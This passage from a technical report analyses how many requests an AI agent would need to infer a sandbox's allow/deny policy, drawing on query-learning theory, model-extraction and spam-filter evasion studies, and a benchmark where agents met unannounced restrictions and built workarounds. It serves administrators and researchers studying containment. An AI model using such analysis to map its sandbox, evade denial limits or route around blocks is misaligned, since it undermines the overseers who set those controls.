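An agent often needs fewer guesses than the worst case suggests. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies counterexamples that are not chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, including random ones. Its example is equivalent to the single-host policy. If the agent names the wrong host, its guess and the true policy differ on only two hosts, the one it named and the one that is open. An opponent would always return the host the agent named, and the agent could need 999 guesses to learn the policy. A random counterexample is the open host half the time, so the agent needs only about two counterexamples on average.

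Fewer guesses do not necessarily mean fewer requests, however. In that example, each counterexample is one of two hosts among 1,000, so finding one by random sampling takes 500 requests on average. Finding two takes about 1,000 requests, as many as trying every host in turn.

### What an approximate answer leaves out

A guess that meets the 5% target may still be wrong on one in twenty of the requests the agent samples from, and the agent can't tell which ones. It will tend to miss rare cases. Suppose a policy over 20 attributes has one common combination and one that requires ten specific attributes. If the agent samples all requests with equal probability, at most one in 1,024 fits the rare combination. Once the agent has learned the common one, its next batch of 88 requests has about an 8% chance of revealing the other. The agent will probably stop after that batch, and by Angluin's standard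 it has succeeded, since its guess is wrong on less than 0.1% of requests. But an auditor would want to find the rare combination, because it could be a forgotten exception that permits something harmful.

A guess from Angluin's algorithm for combinations permits only what the policy permits, so the agent has a reliable list of things it can do and is uncertain only about the rest. A guess from L\* can be wrong both by permitting names that the policy denies and by denying names that the policy permits.

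An agent can learn what a policy usually does from a small sample of requests, but sampling can't prove that the policy has no exceptions. The size of each batch grows in proportion to 1/ε, so reducing the permitted error ε from 5% to 0.1% raises the first batch from 74 requests to 3,689. Ruling out even one mistake among the roughly one million requests that 20 attributes allow would take a first batch of about 3.9 million, nearly four times as many as trying each request once.

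The table gives the bounds for exact learning at *n* = 20. For methods that normally need equivalence queries, it then gives totals for approximate learning. These totals are upper limits with ε = δ = 5%, and the automaton's total assumes that the sampled names have at most 20 characters.

| Policy form | Assumptions | Bound for exact learning | Value for *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on a scale of *n* values | One cutoff, no exceptions | log₂(*n* + 1) requests, rounded up | 5 requests |
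| All required attributes present, out of *n* | One permitted request to start from | *n* requests | 20 requests |
| The same, with at most *d* required | The same, and the agent knows *d* | On the order of *d* log *n* requests | At most 12 requests for *d* = 2 |
| Any of *m* combinations of *n* attributes | Extra attributes never cause a denial; equivalence queries return counterexamples | *mn* membership and *m* + 1 equivalence queries | For *m* = 5: 100 membership and 6 equivalence queries; with sampling, 754 requests |
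| Finite automaton with *n* states and *k* characters | Equivalence queries return counterexamples of at most *L* characters | *n*²(1 + *k*) + *n* log₂ *L* membership and *n* equivalence queries | For *k* = 2 and *L* = 20: about 1,300 membership and 20 equivalence queries; with sampling, about 5,400 requests |

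## Policies that take very many requests

Under some policies, each answer settles only the request that produced it, so even an ideal agent has to try the possibilities one by one. Binary search is faster because one answer about a size also gives the agent the answer for many other sizes.

### A single permitted combination

Suppose *n* yes-or-no attributes describe each request, and the policy permits exactly one combination of them. With 20 attributes there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. This is the same problem as Angluin's single hidden string, so an agent needs 1,048,575 requests in the worst case to identify the permitted combination. The rule is still short, because it only states whether each of the 20 attributes must be present or absent.

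Angluin proves this bound by imagining an opponent who answers the agent's requests without choosing a policy in advance. The opponent keeps a list of every combination that could still be the permitted one. Whenever the agent tries a combination, the opponent denies it and crosses it off. Every combination still on the list fits all the answers so far, so the agent can't be sure of the policy until only one is left. Each request removes at most one combination, so getting from 2^*n* down to one takes 2^*n* − 1 requests.

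The argument also applies to a real sandbox, whose policy is fixed. If the agent follows a fixed method, some combination is the last one left on the opponent's list. A sandbox that permits only that combination would give the agent the same denials. An agent that tries combinations in random order has no single worst policy, but it still needs about 524,000 requests on average. At one request per second, that takes about six days on average and about twelve in the worst case.

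Angluin shows that the same bound holds for less extreme policies, as long as every two of the *N* policies have the same set of permitted requests in common. For example, a published list with one unknown private host added can take 999 requests to learn. If a policy opens 999 of 1,000 hosts and blocks one, finding the blocked host also takes 999 requests in the worst case.

### Allowlists of unrelated names

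Suppose an agent knows that a policy opens exactly ten of 1,000 hosts, and that the host names don't indicate which ones. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so the counting minimum is 78 requests, but the worst case is 999. An opponent can arrange the answers so that after 998 requests the agent has found nine open hosts and 989 closed ones, and either of the remaining two could be the tenth open host.

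Group testing would close most of this gap, but the agent can't use it because each network connection goes to only one host. If a single request could test whether any of 500 hosts is open, the agent could find all ten open hosts in at most 110 tests.

An agent needs many more requests if it doesn't have a list of candidates. There are about 209 billion possible names of eight lowercase letters, and trying all of them at ten requests per second would take about 660 years.

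### Combination locks

Some policies depend on the order of the agent's actions. For example, a sandbox might permit a software release only after the agent has completed certain steps in order. A finite automaton can express such a rule. An automaton that accepts just one sequence of *n* steps needs only *n* + 2 states: one for the start, one for each correct step, and one that it enters after any wrong step and stays in for the rest of the sequence.

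This automaton works like a combination lock, which stays shut whether the first digit or the last is wrong. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) describes the resulting argument as "based on passwords". The argument shows that no algorithm can learn automata in polynomial time from membership queries alone, even if it is given a limit on the number of states. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

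An agent can learn a required sequence of actions in far fewer tries if the sandbox denies each wrong step immediately, because the agent then knows which step was wrong. In a hypothetical sandbox with ten kinds of action, one sequence of six unlocks a release. If the sandbox accepts every step and refuses only at the end, the agent may need 999,999 tries to learn the sequence. If it refuses a wrong step immediately, the agent needs at most nine tries to identify each step, or 54 in total.

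An agent that doesn't know a limit on the number of states can never be certain that it has learned the rule. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) attributes this result to Moore, who showed that membership queries alone cannot identify an automaton in finite time. However many sequences the agent has tested, a larger automaton could give the same answers to all of them and a different answer to a longer one. For example, if the agent has tried every name of up to 30 characters, the policy might still permit one name of 31.

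Engineers who learn automata from real software face the same difficulty. According to *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025), they approximate equivalence queries with systematic testing. But if the software accepts only one secret sequence, the guess that it denies everything passes any set of tests that omits that sequence.

### Short rules that are costly to confirm

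An agent may guess a rule correctly and still need many requests to confirm it. Take 20 attributes in ten pairs, and a policy that permits any request containing both members of at least one pair:

(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₃ and *x*₄) or … or (*x*₁₉ and *x*₂₀)

Even if the agent has guessed this rule, it needs 1,034 requests to be certain the guess is right. This assumes the agent knows that the policy is monotone (extra attributes never cause a denial), but nothing else about the rule's form.

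A version with two pairs, "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)", shows why. Of the 16 possible requests, the agent must make these six:

- **Minimal permitted requests:** *ab* and *cd*. Removing any attribute from one of these causes a denial.
- **Maximal denied requests:** *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. Adding any attribute to one of these completes a pair, so the policy permits the result.

If the agent never requests *ac*, it can't rule out that the policy permits *ac* as a third combination. Every larger request that contains *a* and *c* also contains a complete pair, so no other answer would reveal the exception. Similarly, if the agent never requests *ab*, it can't rule out that the policy denies *ab* alone and permits it only with *c* or *d* added.

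The six answers are also enough to determine the other ten by monotonicity, because every other permitted request contains *ab* or *cd*, and every other denied request is part of one of the four maximal denied requests.

With ten pairs, the ten minimal permitted requests are the pairs themselves. Each maximal denied request contains exactly one attribute from every pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Each extra pair adds one minimal permitted request but doubles the number of maximal denied ones. With 30 pairs, the agent would need more than a billion requests.

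The length of a rule doesn't reliably predict how many requests it takes to confirm. A rule that requires ten particular attributes out of 20 has one minimal permitted request and ten maximal denied ones, so 11 requests confirm it. The rule "at least ten of the 20 attributes must be present" is just as short, but it has 184,756 minimal permitted requests and 167,960 maximal denied ones. Confirming it therefore takes 352,716 requests, about a third of all possible requests.

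### What the agent assumes about the rule

The agent needs so many requests because it can't rule out exceptions in advance. If it knew that the policy counts attributes and compares the total with a threshold, there would be only 22 possible thresholds, including one that permits everything and one that permits nothing. Binary search would find the right one in five requests instead of 352,716.

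The ten-pair rule also becomes much easier to learn if the agent knows that the rule is read-once, meaning that it mentions each attribute only once. Adding a combination of attributes from different pairs would generally make the rule mention some attributes twice, so the agent has far fewer exceptions to consider. *Learning read-once formulas with queries* (Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski, 1993) gives an algorithm that learns any monotone read-once rule from membership queries alone. It uses on the order of *n*² queries for *n* attributes, and *n*² is 400 for 20 attributes.

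A simpler method works if the agent also knows that no two combinations share an attribute. The agent starts with all 20 attributes present and tests them one at a time, as with a conjunction, until only a pair remains. It sets that pair aside and repeats this with the other 18 attributes, then 16, and so on. This takes 110 requests (20 + 18 + … + 2), plus ten to check that the policy permits each starting set. The full algorithm must also handle nested rules such as "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", where *a* appears once although it belongs to both combinations, *ab* and *ac*.

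If a rule can require attributes to be absent, learning it can take very many requests even when the agent knows the rule is read-once. A policy that permits only one combination mentions each attribute exactly once, but learning it still takes 2^*n* − 1 requests. Angluin and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all read-once rules from membership queries alone.

Knowing how many combinations the rule contains also helps. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, show that well-chosen examples can identify a monotone rule with *k* combinations using at most *k* examples plus one for each attribute mentioned. That makes 30 for the ten-pair rule, because each pair needs one permitted request containing both attributes and two denied requests containing one attribute each. Goldman and Kearns emphasize that the learner must know *k*. Without it, the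 learner can tell from the examples that there are at least ten combinations but can't rule out an eleventh.

For the ten-pair rule, the agent's assumptions change the number of requests as follows:

| What the agent knows about the rule's form | Task | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Confirm a correct guess | 1,048,576 |
| Monotone | Confirm a correct guess | 1,034 |
| Monotone, with no attribute in two combinations | Learn the rule | At most 120 |
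| Monotone, with at most ten combinations | Confirm a correct guess | At most 30 |

### Teaching dimension and certificates

Goldman and Kearns defined a general measure of how many requests it takes to confirm a rule. They imagine a helpful teacher who knows the policy and shows the learner a set of requests with their answers. The teaching dimension of a policy class is the number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest policy in the class. No learner can guarantee identifying the policy with fewer membership queries, because the teacher could use the learner's queries and their answers as examples.

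The teaching dimension can be far below the query count. When the policy permits exactly one combination, the teacher needs only one example, the permitted request, but a learner without a teacher may need 1,048,575 requests to find it. If the class also includes the policy that denies everything, the teaching dimension rises to 1,048,576, because the teacher must show a denial for every combination to prove that the policy permits nothing.

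The extended teaching dimension, which gave the second lower bound on the query count, avoids this problem because it also covers patterns of answers that fit no policy in the class. Hegedüs (1995) proved in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* that a polynomial number of membership queries is enough to learn a class if and only if its extended teaching dimension is polynomial.

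Hellerstein and colleagues studied learners that can also use equivalence queries. They showed in 1996 that a polynomial number of membership and equivalence queries is enough to learn a class exactly when the class has certificates of polynomial size, as Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues explain in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*. A certificate is a set of answers that proves that no policy in the class fits. For example, if a request is permitted but is denied once attributes are added, those two answers prove that the policy isn't monotone.

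The class of monotone rules with at most *k* combinations has small certificates. To prove that a monotone rule has more than *k* combinations, it is enough to show *k* + 1 minimal permitted requests and the denials that result from removing each of their attributes one at a time. That takes at most (*k* + 1)(*n* + 1) answers, or 231 for ten combinations and 20 attributes. This is consistent with the fact that Angluin's algorithm needs few queries to learn such rules when it receives counterexamples.

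Hellerstein and colleagues also found a condition under which the ordinary teaching dimension determines whether a polynomial number of membership queries is enough. According to *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, by Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, the class must be projection-closed, meaning that fixing any attribute as present or absent in one of its policies always gives a policy in the class. The class of policies that each permit exactly one combination of attributes isn't projection-closed. If the permitted combination requires an attribute to be absent, fixing that attribute as present gives a policy that denies everything, which isn't in the class.

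Hayashi and colleagues explain these results using the idea of a good query, which eliminates at least a certain share of the remaining candidates whatever the answer. If some group of candidates has no good query, an opponent can keep giving answers that reveal very little. An administrator can apply this idea by looking for a large group of plausible policies for which no request is a good query.

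A polynomial bound on the number of requests can be small or very large. Both *n*² and *n*¹⁰ are polynomial, but for 20 attributes the first is 400 and the second is about ten trillion, far more than the number of possible requests. For a particular sandbox, it is better to calculate the actual bounds.

### When a large bound gives little protection

A worst-case bound for a class of policies guarantees only that at least one policy in the class is hard to learn. The class of automata with 22 states includes a lock with a million combinations, but also the rule "permit names that begin with *a*". An administrator can't rely on the bound without checking which kind of policy the sandbox has.

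A policy that is hard to reconstruct may still block few requests. Confirming the ten-pair rule takes 1,034 requests, but a request with all 20 attributes succeeds on the first try. If each attribute is present or absent at random, the policy permits about 94% of requests, since the chance that all ten pairs are incomplete is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If a policy permits only one combination, however, finding that combination is the same task as learning the policy.

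An approximate answer is cheap even for a lock. Angluin shows that a learner can approximately identify a single hidden string of *n* binary digits from

(2/ε)(*n* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

random examples, rounded up. For *n* = 20 and ε = δ = 5%, that is 675. If the hidden string is common among the examples, the learner will probably see it. If it is rare, the learner can name any string it hasn't seen and be wrong on very few requests. The second outcome is enough to predict most denials, but it doesn't open the lock.

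The bounds also assume that the agent doesn't know in advance which policies in the class are more likely. Suppose that 90% of administrators choose one of 100 typical combinations out of the 1,048,576 possible, and that the agent knows which 100. The agent then has a 90% chance of finding the permitted combination within 100 requests, although the worst case is still 1,048,575. Host names carry the same risk, because people tend to choose names that describe what a host does. A randomly generated name gives the agent no basis for a guess.

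Leaked records of successful requests can remove the protection that a large query count provides. The teaching dimension measures how many examples a helpful teacher must give to identify the policy, and a log or a build script may happen to contain those examples. If the policy permits only one combination, one record of a successful request is enough. If the agent knows that exactly ten of 1,000 hosts are open, ten records, one for each open host, replace up to 999 requests. Before relying on a large query count, an administrator should therefore search the files that the agent can read for the names on the allowlist.

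## Query counts measured in model extraction and policy inference

Experiments measure how many queries a particular learner used on a particular target, whereas theory gives worst-case bounds. Most of the experiments come from research on model extraction, in which someone builds a copy of a hidden model from its answers to chosen inputs. A smaller group of studies counts the access requests needed to work out who may open which records in an application.

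A hidden classifier, like an authorization policy, is a function that a learner can evaluate only by submitting inputs. It may return just a label or a more detailed answer.

### Confidence scores and bare labels

By 2016, several cloud companies let customers upload data, train a model on it and pay for predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested whether a customer could copy such a model just by using it. They trained the target models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Both services returned each label with a confidence score, the probability or degree of certainty the model assigned to it.

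Copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits took 650 queries on Amazon, and copying one that predicts people's income took 1,485. Copying two models on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Every copy gave the same label as the original on all the inputs tested. The two Amazon copies took 70 and 149 seconds and cost 7 and 15 cents.

So few queries were enough because each one returned a score, which gave the learner an equation. The simplest of these models multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. The unknowns are the *d* weights and the constant, so *d* + 1 suitable equations determine the whole model. A model with 40 inputs therefore takes 41 queries.

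A bare label reveals only which side of the boundary an input falls on. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their experiments with labels alone, averaging over several data sets:

| Type of model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | 41 | about 2,050 | 50 times |
| Linear, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | 100 times |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20 times |

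The neural network copied from labels agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs, compared with more than 99.9% for the copy made from scores. For the two-class models, reaching 99% agreement took only 827 labels.

Changing only the replies, with the models left the same, raised the number of queries needed by a factor of 20 to 100. This is the closest measured equivalent of making a denial less informative. Copying became slower but remained practical, since 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60 at Amazon's price at the time.

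Rounding the scores hindered copying much less than removing them did. For linear models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from the same number of labels alone. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, while a two-class label carries at most one bit. A somewhat vague denial message may likewise reveal most of what a detailed one would.

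### When the answer identifies the rule

The BigML models were decision trees, which resemble authorization policies more closely than linear models do. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a number exceeds some threshold, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Each leaf works like a rule that gives the same label to any input meeting a list of conditions.

The confidence score often differed from leaf to leaf, so the learner could use it to tell which leaf had produced the answer. A denial that names the rule behind it helps an agent in the same way. Copying was less reliable when several leaves shared a score. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the basic method produced a copy that was right on 92% of test inputs and 86% of randomly chosen ones.

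BigML also accepted incomplete queries. If a query left out an input that the tree needed, the reply identified that input. A method that used these replies copied the 193-leaf tree perfectly. For the largest tree, with 318 leaves, it reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. A sandbox gives similar help when its denials identify the condition that a request failed to meet.

Rounding affected trees differently from linear models. For most of the classification trees, rounding the scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened the method because it made more leaves look alike. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone, so their results don't show how many queries the scores saved for trees.

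### Copying larger models from labels

Research on model extraction has since moved to larger models. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Every paper that compared copying from labels with copying from probabilities found that probabilities produced better copies.

Their own experiments used only labels. The targets were three classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories, and the learner could make between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. They measured fidelity, the share of test images on which the copy and the target give the same label. The table shows results for the most accurate target. "Pretrained" means the copy started from a network already trained on a large collection of other images.

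| Starting point of the copy | Images used as queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries | After 10,000 | After 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Target's own training set | 48% | 79% | 90% |
| Pretrained | Target's own training set | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Pretrained | A similar set of photographs | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| Pretrained | Computer-generated | 67% | 71% | 74% |

The pretrained copy did better after 1,000 queries than the untrained one did after 10,000. Some of that difference may come from the two networks' different designs, but it fits the theoretical result that prior knowledge can replace many queries. An agent whose underlying model was trained on thousands of configuration files is in a similar position to the pretrained copy.

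The choice of queries also mattered. A copy made with 45,000 queries using computer-generated images was worse than one made with 1,000 queries using the target's own training images. The 45,000-query copy had 97.5% fidelity on held-out computer-generated images but 74% on real photographs, so a learner testing it on generated images would have missed the problem. An agent that tests its guess about a policy on requests it has made up could be misled in the same way.

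The copies also reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The best copy of the most accurate target matched 98% of the correct answers but only 51% of the errors. In an authorization policy, the equivalent of an error is a rule that departs from what the administrator intended, such as a forgotten exception. A learner that relies on what policies usually look like tends to miss such rules.

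### Finding one acceptable input

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) distinguishes between reconstructing a classifier and finding a single input that it accepts and that still serves the sender's purpose. A spammer only needs to do the second. In the paper's model, the spammer has an ideal message, and every change to it weakens the sales pitch. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, can submit any others, and looks for an accepted message that weakens the pitch as little as possible.

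The main results concern linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block the message if the total is too high. If the features are continuous, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an accepted message whose difference from the spammer's preferred message is as close to the minimum as the spammer likes. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

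Copying a linear classifier exactly can take far more queries. For example, a policy that permits only one combination of 20 attributes is a linear classifier, since it can give one point for each correctly set attribute and require all 20. Finding that combination can take 1,048,575 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer avoids such a search by starting with an accepted message. The spammer also needs to know only about features that help with one message, whereas deciding whether a particular present-or-absent feature ever changes the outcome is computationally hard (NP-complete), even for someone who knows every weight.

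Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labeled as spam or legitimate. The filters used about 290,000 features. The simulated spammer worked mainly from a list of 1,000 or 23,000 English words. With the 1,000-word lists, the median search took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. With the 23,000-word list, the median was 119,000 queries for one filter and 261,000 for the other, and the longest search took about 6.5 million. Most searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none ended more than 50% above it.

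These figures exclude searches that failed at the start, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In those runs, the spammer could change only words in the message body and never found one that affected the result.

These counts are large, but copying the filters might have taken far more queries. Tramèr's group used about 50 queries per weight to copy two-class models from labels, with a method Lowd and Meek had developed for continuous features. At that rate, 290,000 weights would take 14.5 million queries. The comparison is rough because the filters' features were either present or absent, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

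The spammer also had an accepted message from the beginning and used all these queries to improve it. Lowd and Meek point out that if every accepted input is equally good, the search takes no queries. The number of requests an agent needs likewise depends on how many substitutes will do. If only one host has the file the agent needs and the policy blocks that host, searching other hosts won't help.

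### Learning who may open which record

Access-control researchers have also counted queries, usually to help people understand systems with poorly documented rules. In *Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2022) extended a method they first published in 2020 for learning policies that grant access based on a chain of relationships. For example, a doctor may open a medical record because the doctor treats the patient it describes. Each rule is a sequence of relationship types, so a finite automaton can express the policy and a version of Angluin's L\* can learn it.

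They tried the method on a simulated health-records system and on Elgg, an open-source social network:

| | Health records | Elgg |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 420 |
| Records or posts and comments | 480 | 560 |
| Relationship types | 8 | 4 |
| States in the learned automaton | 8 | 5 |
| Possible requests | 240,000 | 235,200 |
| Requests made while learning | 40,862 | 15,670 |
| Share of possible requests | 17% | 7% |

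Each L\* query tests whether a given sequence of relationships is enough for access, but the real system only decides whether a particular user may open a particular item. A program between the two translated the queries into requests. For the health records, the learner made about 820,000 queries, including repeats, and the program answered most of them from earlier results and from a complete map of who was related to whom.

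In this setting, a denial was more informative than a success. A denial meant that none of the relationship sequences connecting that user to that item was enough for access. A success meant that at least one sequence was enough but didn't show which one, so the learner sometimes chose the wrong one and had to correct its guess later. An agent has the same difficulty when a request succeeds and more than one rule could have permitted it.

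The counts in the table don't include the requests used to check the finished policy. To answer the learner's equivalence queries, Iyer and Masoumzadeh checked each guess against every possible request. On the health-records system, they also tried checking against random samples. Accuracy was about 99% when the samples covered 40% of possible requests and about 90% when they covered 10%. With the 10% samples, learning and checking together used 48,000 requests, about a fifth of all possible requests.

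On Elgg, the method missed one of the five rules. That rule lets users see a comment on someone else's post only if they are friends with both the post's author and the comment's author. The learner considered only single chains of relationships, so its policy class excluded any rule that requires two at once, and more requests would not have helped. The learned policy never permitted anything that Elgg denied, but it denied some requests that Elgg permitted.

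The purpose of this work is to explain and check policies. In a later paper, *Towards Automated Learning of Access Control Policies Enforced by Web Applications*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2023) say that users could learn how an application protects their data and developers could compare its behavior with its specification.

### Queries as a measure of an administrator's work

Zhang and Fong (2024), in *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, use query counts to measure the work of administering an access policy. Their learner represents a human administrator, and each query represents a decision about whether one person or device should have a certain kind of access to another. The administrator has to keep extending the policy as new people and devices arrive. The paper proves theorems about this model but does not measure real administrators.

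An administrator who considers every possibility makes *kn*² decisions for *n* people and devices and *k* kinds of access. The alternative is to sort newcomers into groups whose members have identical access. The administrator assumes that each newcomer belongs to an existing group and asks only enough questions to choose one. With *m* groups, this takes at most

*k* + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)

decisions. For 1,000 people and devices, three kinds of access and ten groups, the total falls from 3 million to at most 8,994.

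This saving introduces mistakes. When a newcomer belongs to a group the administrator has never seen, the policy is wrong until someone reports the errors. An assumption of the model is that users or reviewers eventually report all of them. In the example, the policy could produce up to 54,000 wrong entries in total if the new groups appear as late as possible. If newcomers are equally likely to come from any of the ten groups, the administrator will have seen every group after about 29 arrivals on average and will make no mistakes after that.

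An agent could use the same shortcut by assuming that an unfamiliar host follows the same rule as similar hosts it has already tried. This would save requests for the same reason, but the agent would not receive a list of its errors. It would discover a mistake only by making a request whose result contradicted its assumption.

People who can read a program's code may not need queries. In *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications*, Zhang, Bali and colleagues (2024) built a tool called Ote that runs a web application's code on many generated inputs and records the conditions under which the application reads from its database. They compared the extracted policies with ones they had written by hand and found several errors in the handwritten versions, including rules that exposed sensitive data to the wrong users. They give no count of black-box queries because Ote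 has access to the program's code.

### How far the results apply to agents

The effect of richer answers probably carries over to agents better than the query counts do. The factors of 20 to 100 may not apply, because Amazon's confidence scores had up to 16 significant digits, while a denial that names one of 50 equally likely rules adds only 5.6 bits.

The number of queries needed depends on the form of the target. Linear models and image classifiers tend to treat similar inputs alike, so each answer gives the learner information about many others. An allowlist of unrelated hosts lacks this regularity, so the 650 queries that copied a digit recognizer can't be used to estimate how many it would take to learn an allowlist. A reviewer model is a closer match because it is also a trained classifier. But its input is a request together with much of a conversation, which is far more varied than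 a small photograph, and the agent can't control all of it.

The learners in these studies also had several advantages:

- **Cheap answers.** Amazon replied in about a tenth of a second. An agent that takes ten seconds over each action would need three days to make 26,000 requests. A script could go much faster under a fixed network rule, but not where a reviewer model has to consider each action.
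- **Consistent answers.** The targets didn't change during the experiments, and the same input always got the same answer. A fixed sandbox rule behaves this way too, but a reviewer may not. Lowd and Meek left open how well their approach would work against a classifier that gives inconsistent answers or that its owner often retrains.
- **No side effects.** Asking for a prediction changes nothing, while an agent's requests can have real effects. The counts are therefore more relevant to rules about reading and downloading than to rules about destructive actions.
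- **A free choice of queries.** The health-records learner could submit requests on behalf of any of the 500 users. An agent usually has one identity, so it can't see how the policy treats anyone else.

These advantages suggest that an agent would need more requests than the learners in these experiments to learn a policy of the same form equally well. However, an agent may already know a product's default rules, which would reduce the number of requests it needs. Except for the pretrained image classifiers, the learners started with little information about their targets beyond the general form.

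None of these studies used a language-model agent as the learner, and none measured how much of a policy an agent could deliberately map before a denial limit stopped it. Oliynyk and colleagues came closest by capping the number of queries, but their smallest cap was 1,000 and counted every answer. A denial limit might stop an agent after a handful of refusals but allow any number of permitted requests. The studies also don't show how much faster an agent learns when denials give reasons. Measuring that would require running the same agent under the same policy, once with unexplained denials and once with explained ones, and testing after each refusal how well it predicts the answers to requests it hasn't made.

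## How often agents are denied in ordinary work, and what they do next

The learners in those experiments chose their queries in order to learn. An agent doing ordinary work makes requests for other reasons, but the answers still reveal parts of the policy. An administrator who suspects deliberate probing has to compare the agent's number of denials with the number that harmless work produces.

### A benchmark with unannounced restrictions

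The most detailed count of denials comes from Boundary-Bench, the benchmark that Davidovich and colleagues built for *Permission Denied*. It adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. The researchers tested twelve models, eight of them in the developer's own coding harness. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 trials.

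Each policy keeps the restrictions of the one before and adds more. Under the control policy, the agent runs as administrator with an open network and a writable file system. The "non-root" policy removes administrator rights. The strictest policy further limits privileges and applies the network and file limits described earlier, with 205 domains on its allowlist. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only a bare "403" for a blocked domain and the operating system's usual error message for a forbidden write.

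Seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy because their instructions require something it forbids, such as installing a program in a protected folder. For the other 82, the researchers confirmed that a permitted solution exists. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the remaining 32. Runs on these 82 tasks ended as follows:

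| Policy | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

The success rate fell by 7.4 percentage points under the strictest policy, but agents gave up early hardly more often. Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions 37%. Successful runs also took 13% more time, 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than successful runs by the same agent on the same task under the control policy.

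On the full set of 89 tasks, every agent succeeded less often and cost more, but in very different proportions. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points while its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose the least, by 16%.

Of the 82 solvable tasks, the 32 that had needed new solutions accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high as under the control policy. On the 50 tasks with a working reference solution, success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and cost rose by 14%.

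To find out why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks, then read all 200 records from the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, although success held at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. They attribute 97% of the increase to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. They tested only one model on two tasks, so their explanation may not account for Grok's much larger increase.

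These results come from a single benchmark, with three trials for each combination of agent, task and policy, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. Because the strictest policy tightens several restrictions at once, the results can't show how much each one contributed.

### What the agents ran into

Davidovich and colleagues counted denials only in trials with complete records, which left 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strictest policy. In 675 of these, or about a third, the agent met at least one denial. Some trials met more than one kind:

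| Restriction | Trials with a denial | Total denials | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The network average overstates what the agents could have learned, because it includes repeat attempts, which reveal nothing new when the allowlist is fixed. The researchers estimate that 62% of network denials came from retrying a destination that the sandbox had already blocked in the same trial. One destination drew 86 repeat attempts. The other 38% come to about 2,000 denials, or roughly four different blocked destinations per affected trial.

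The repeats may come from package installers rather than the model, because installers often retry failed downloads automatically and the records can't distinguish those retries from deliberate ones. Agents never repeated a request after the errors for a read-only file or a forbidden privileged operation. Those errors look final, unlike a network failure, which can look temporary.

The number of denials is also a poor guide to how much a restriction reduces success. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points of lost success, but the non-root policy produced only 482 recorded denials, compared with 5,800 under the strictest policy.

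How often agents were denied depended heavily on the task. Fourteen of the 88 tasks with usable records produced no denials, while five produced more than half of all denials. Agents were denied at least once in 14% of trials on tasks with a working reference solution, 52% on tasks that needed a new one and 68% on the impossible tasks. An administrator who sees many denials should therefore check whether the task fits the policy before suspecting the agent.

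One statistics task shows a typical search. In 31 of its 36 trials, the main download sites for packages in the programming language R returned "403". The agents tried other download sites until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository. They needed only one open host and stopped looking when they found it, so they learned little about the rest of the allowlist.

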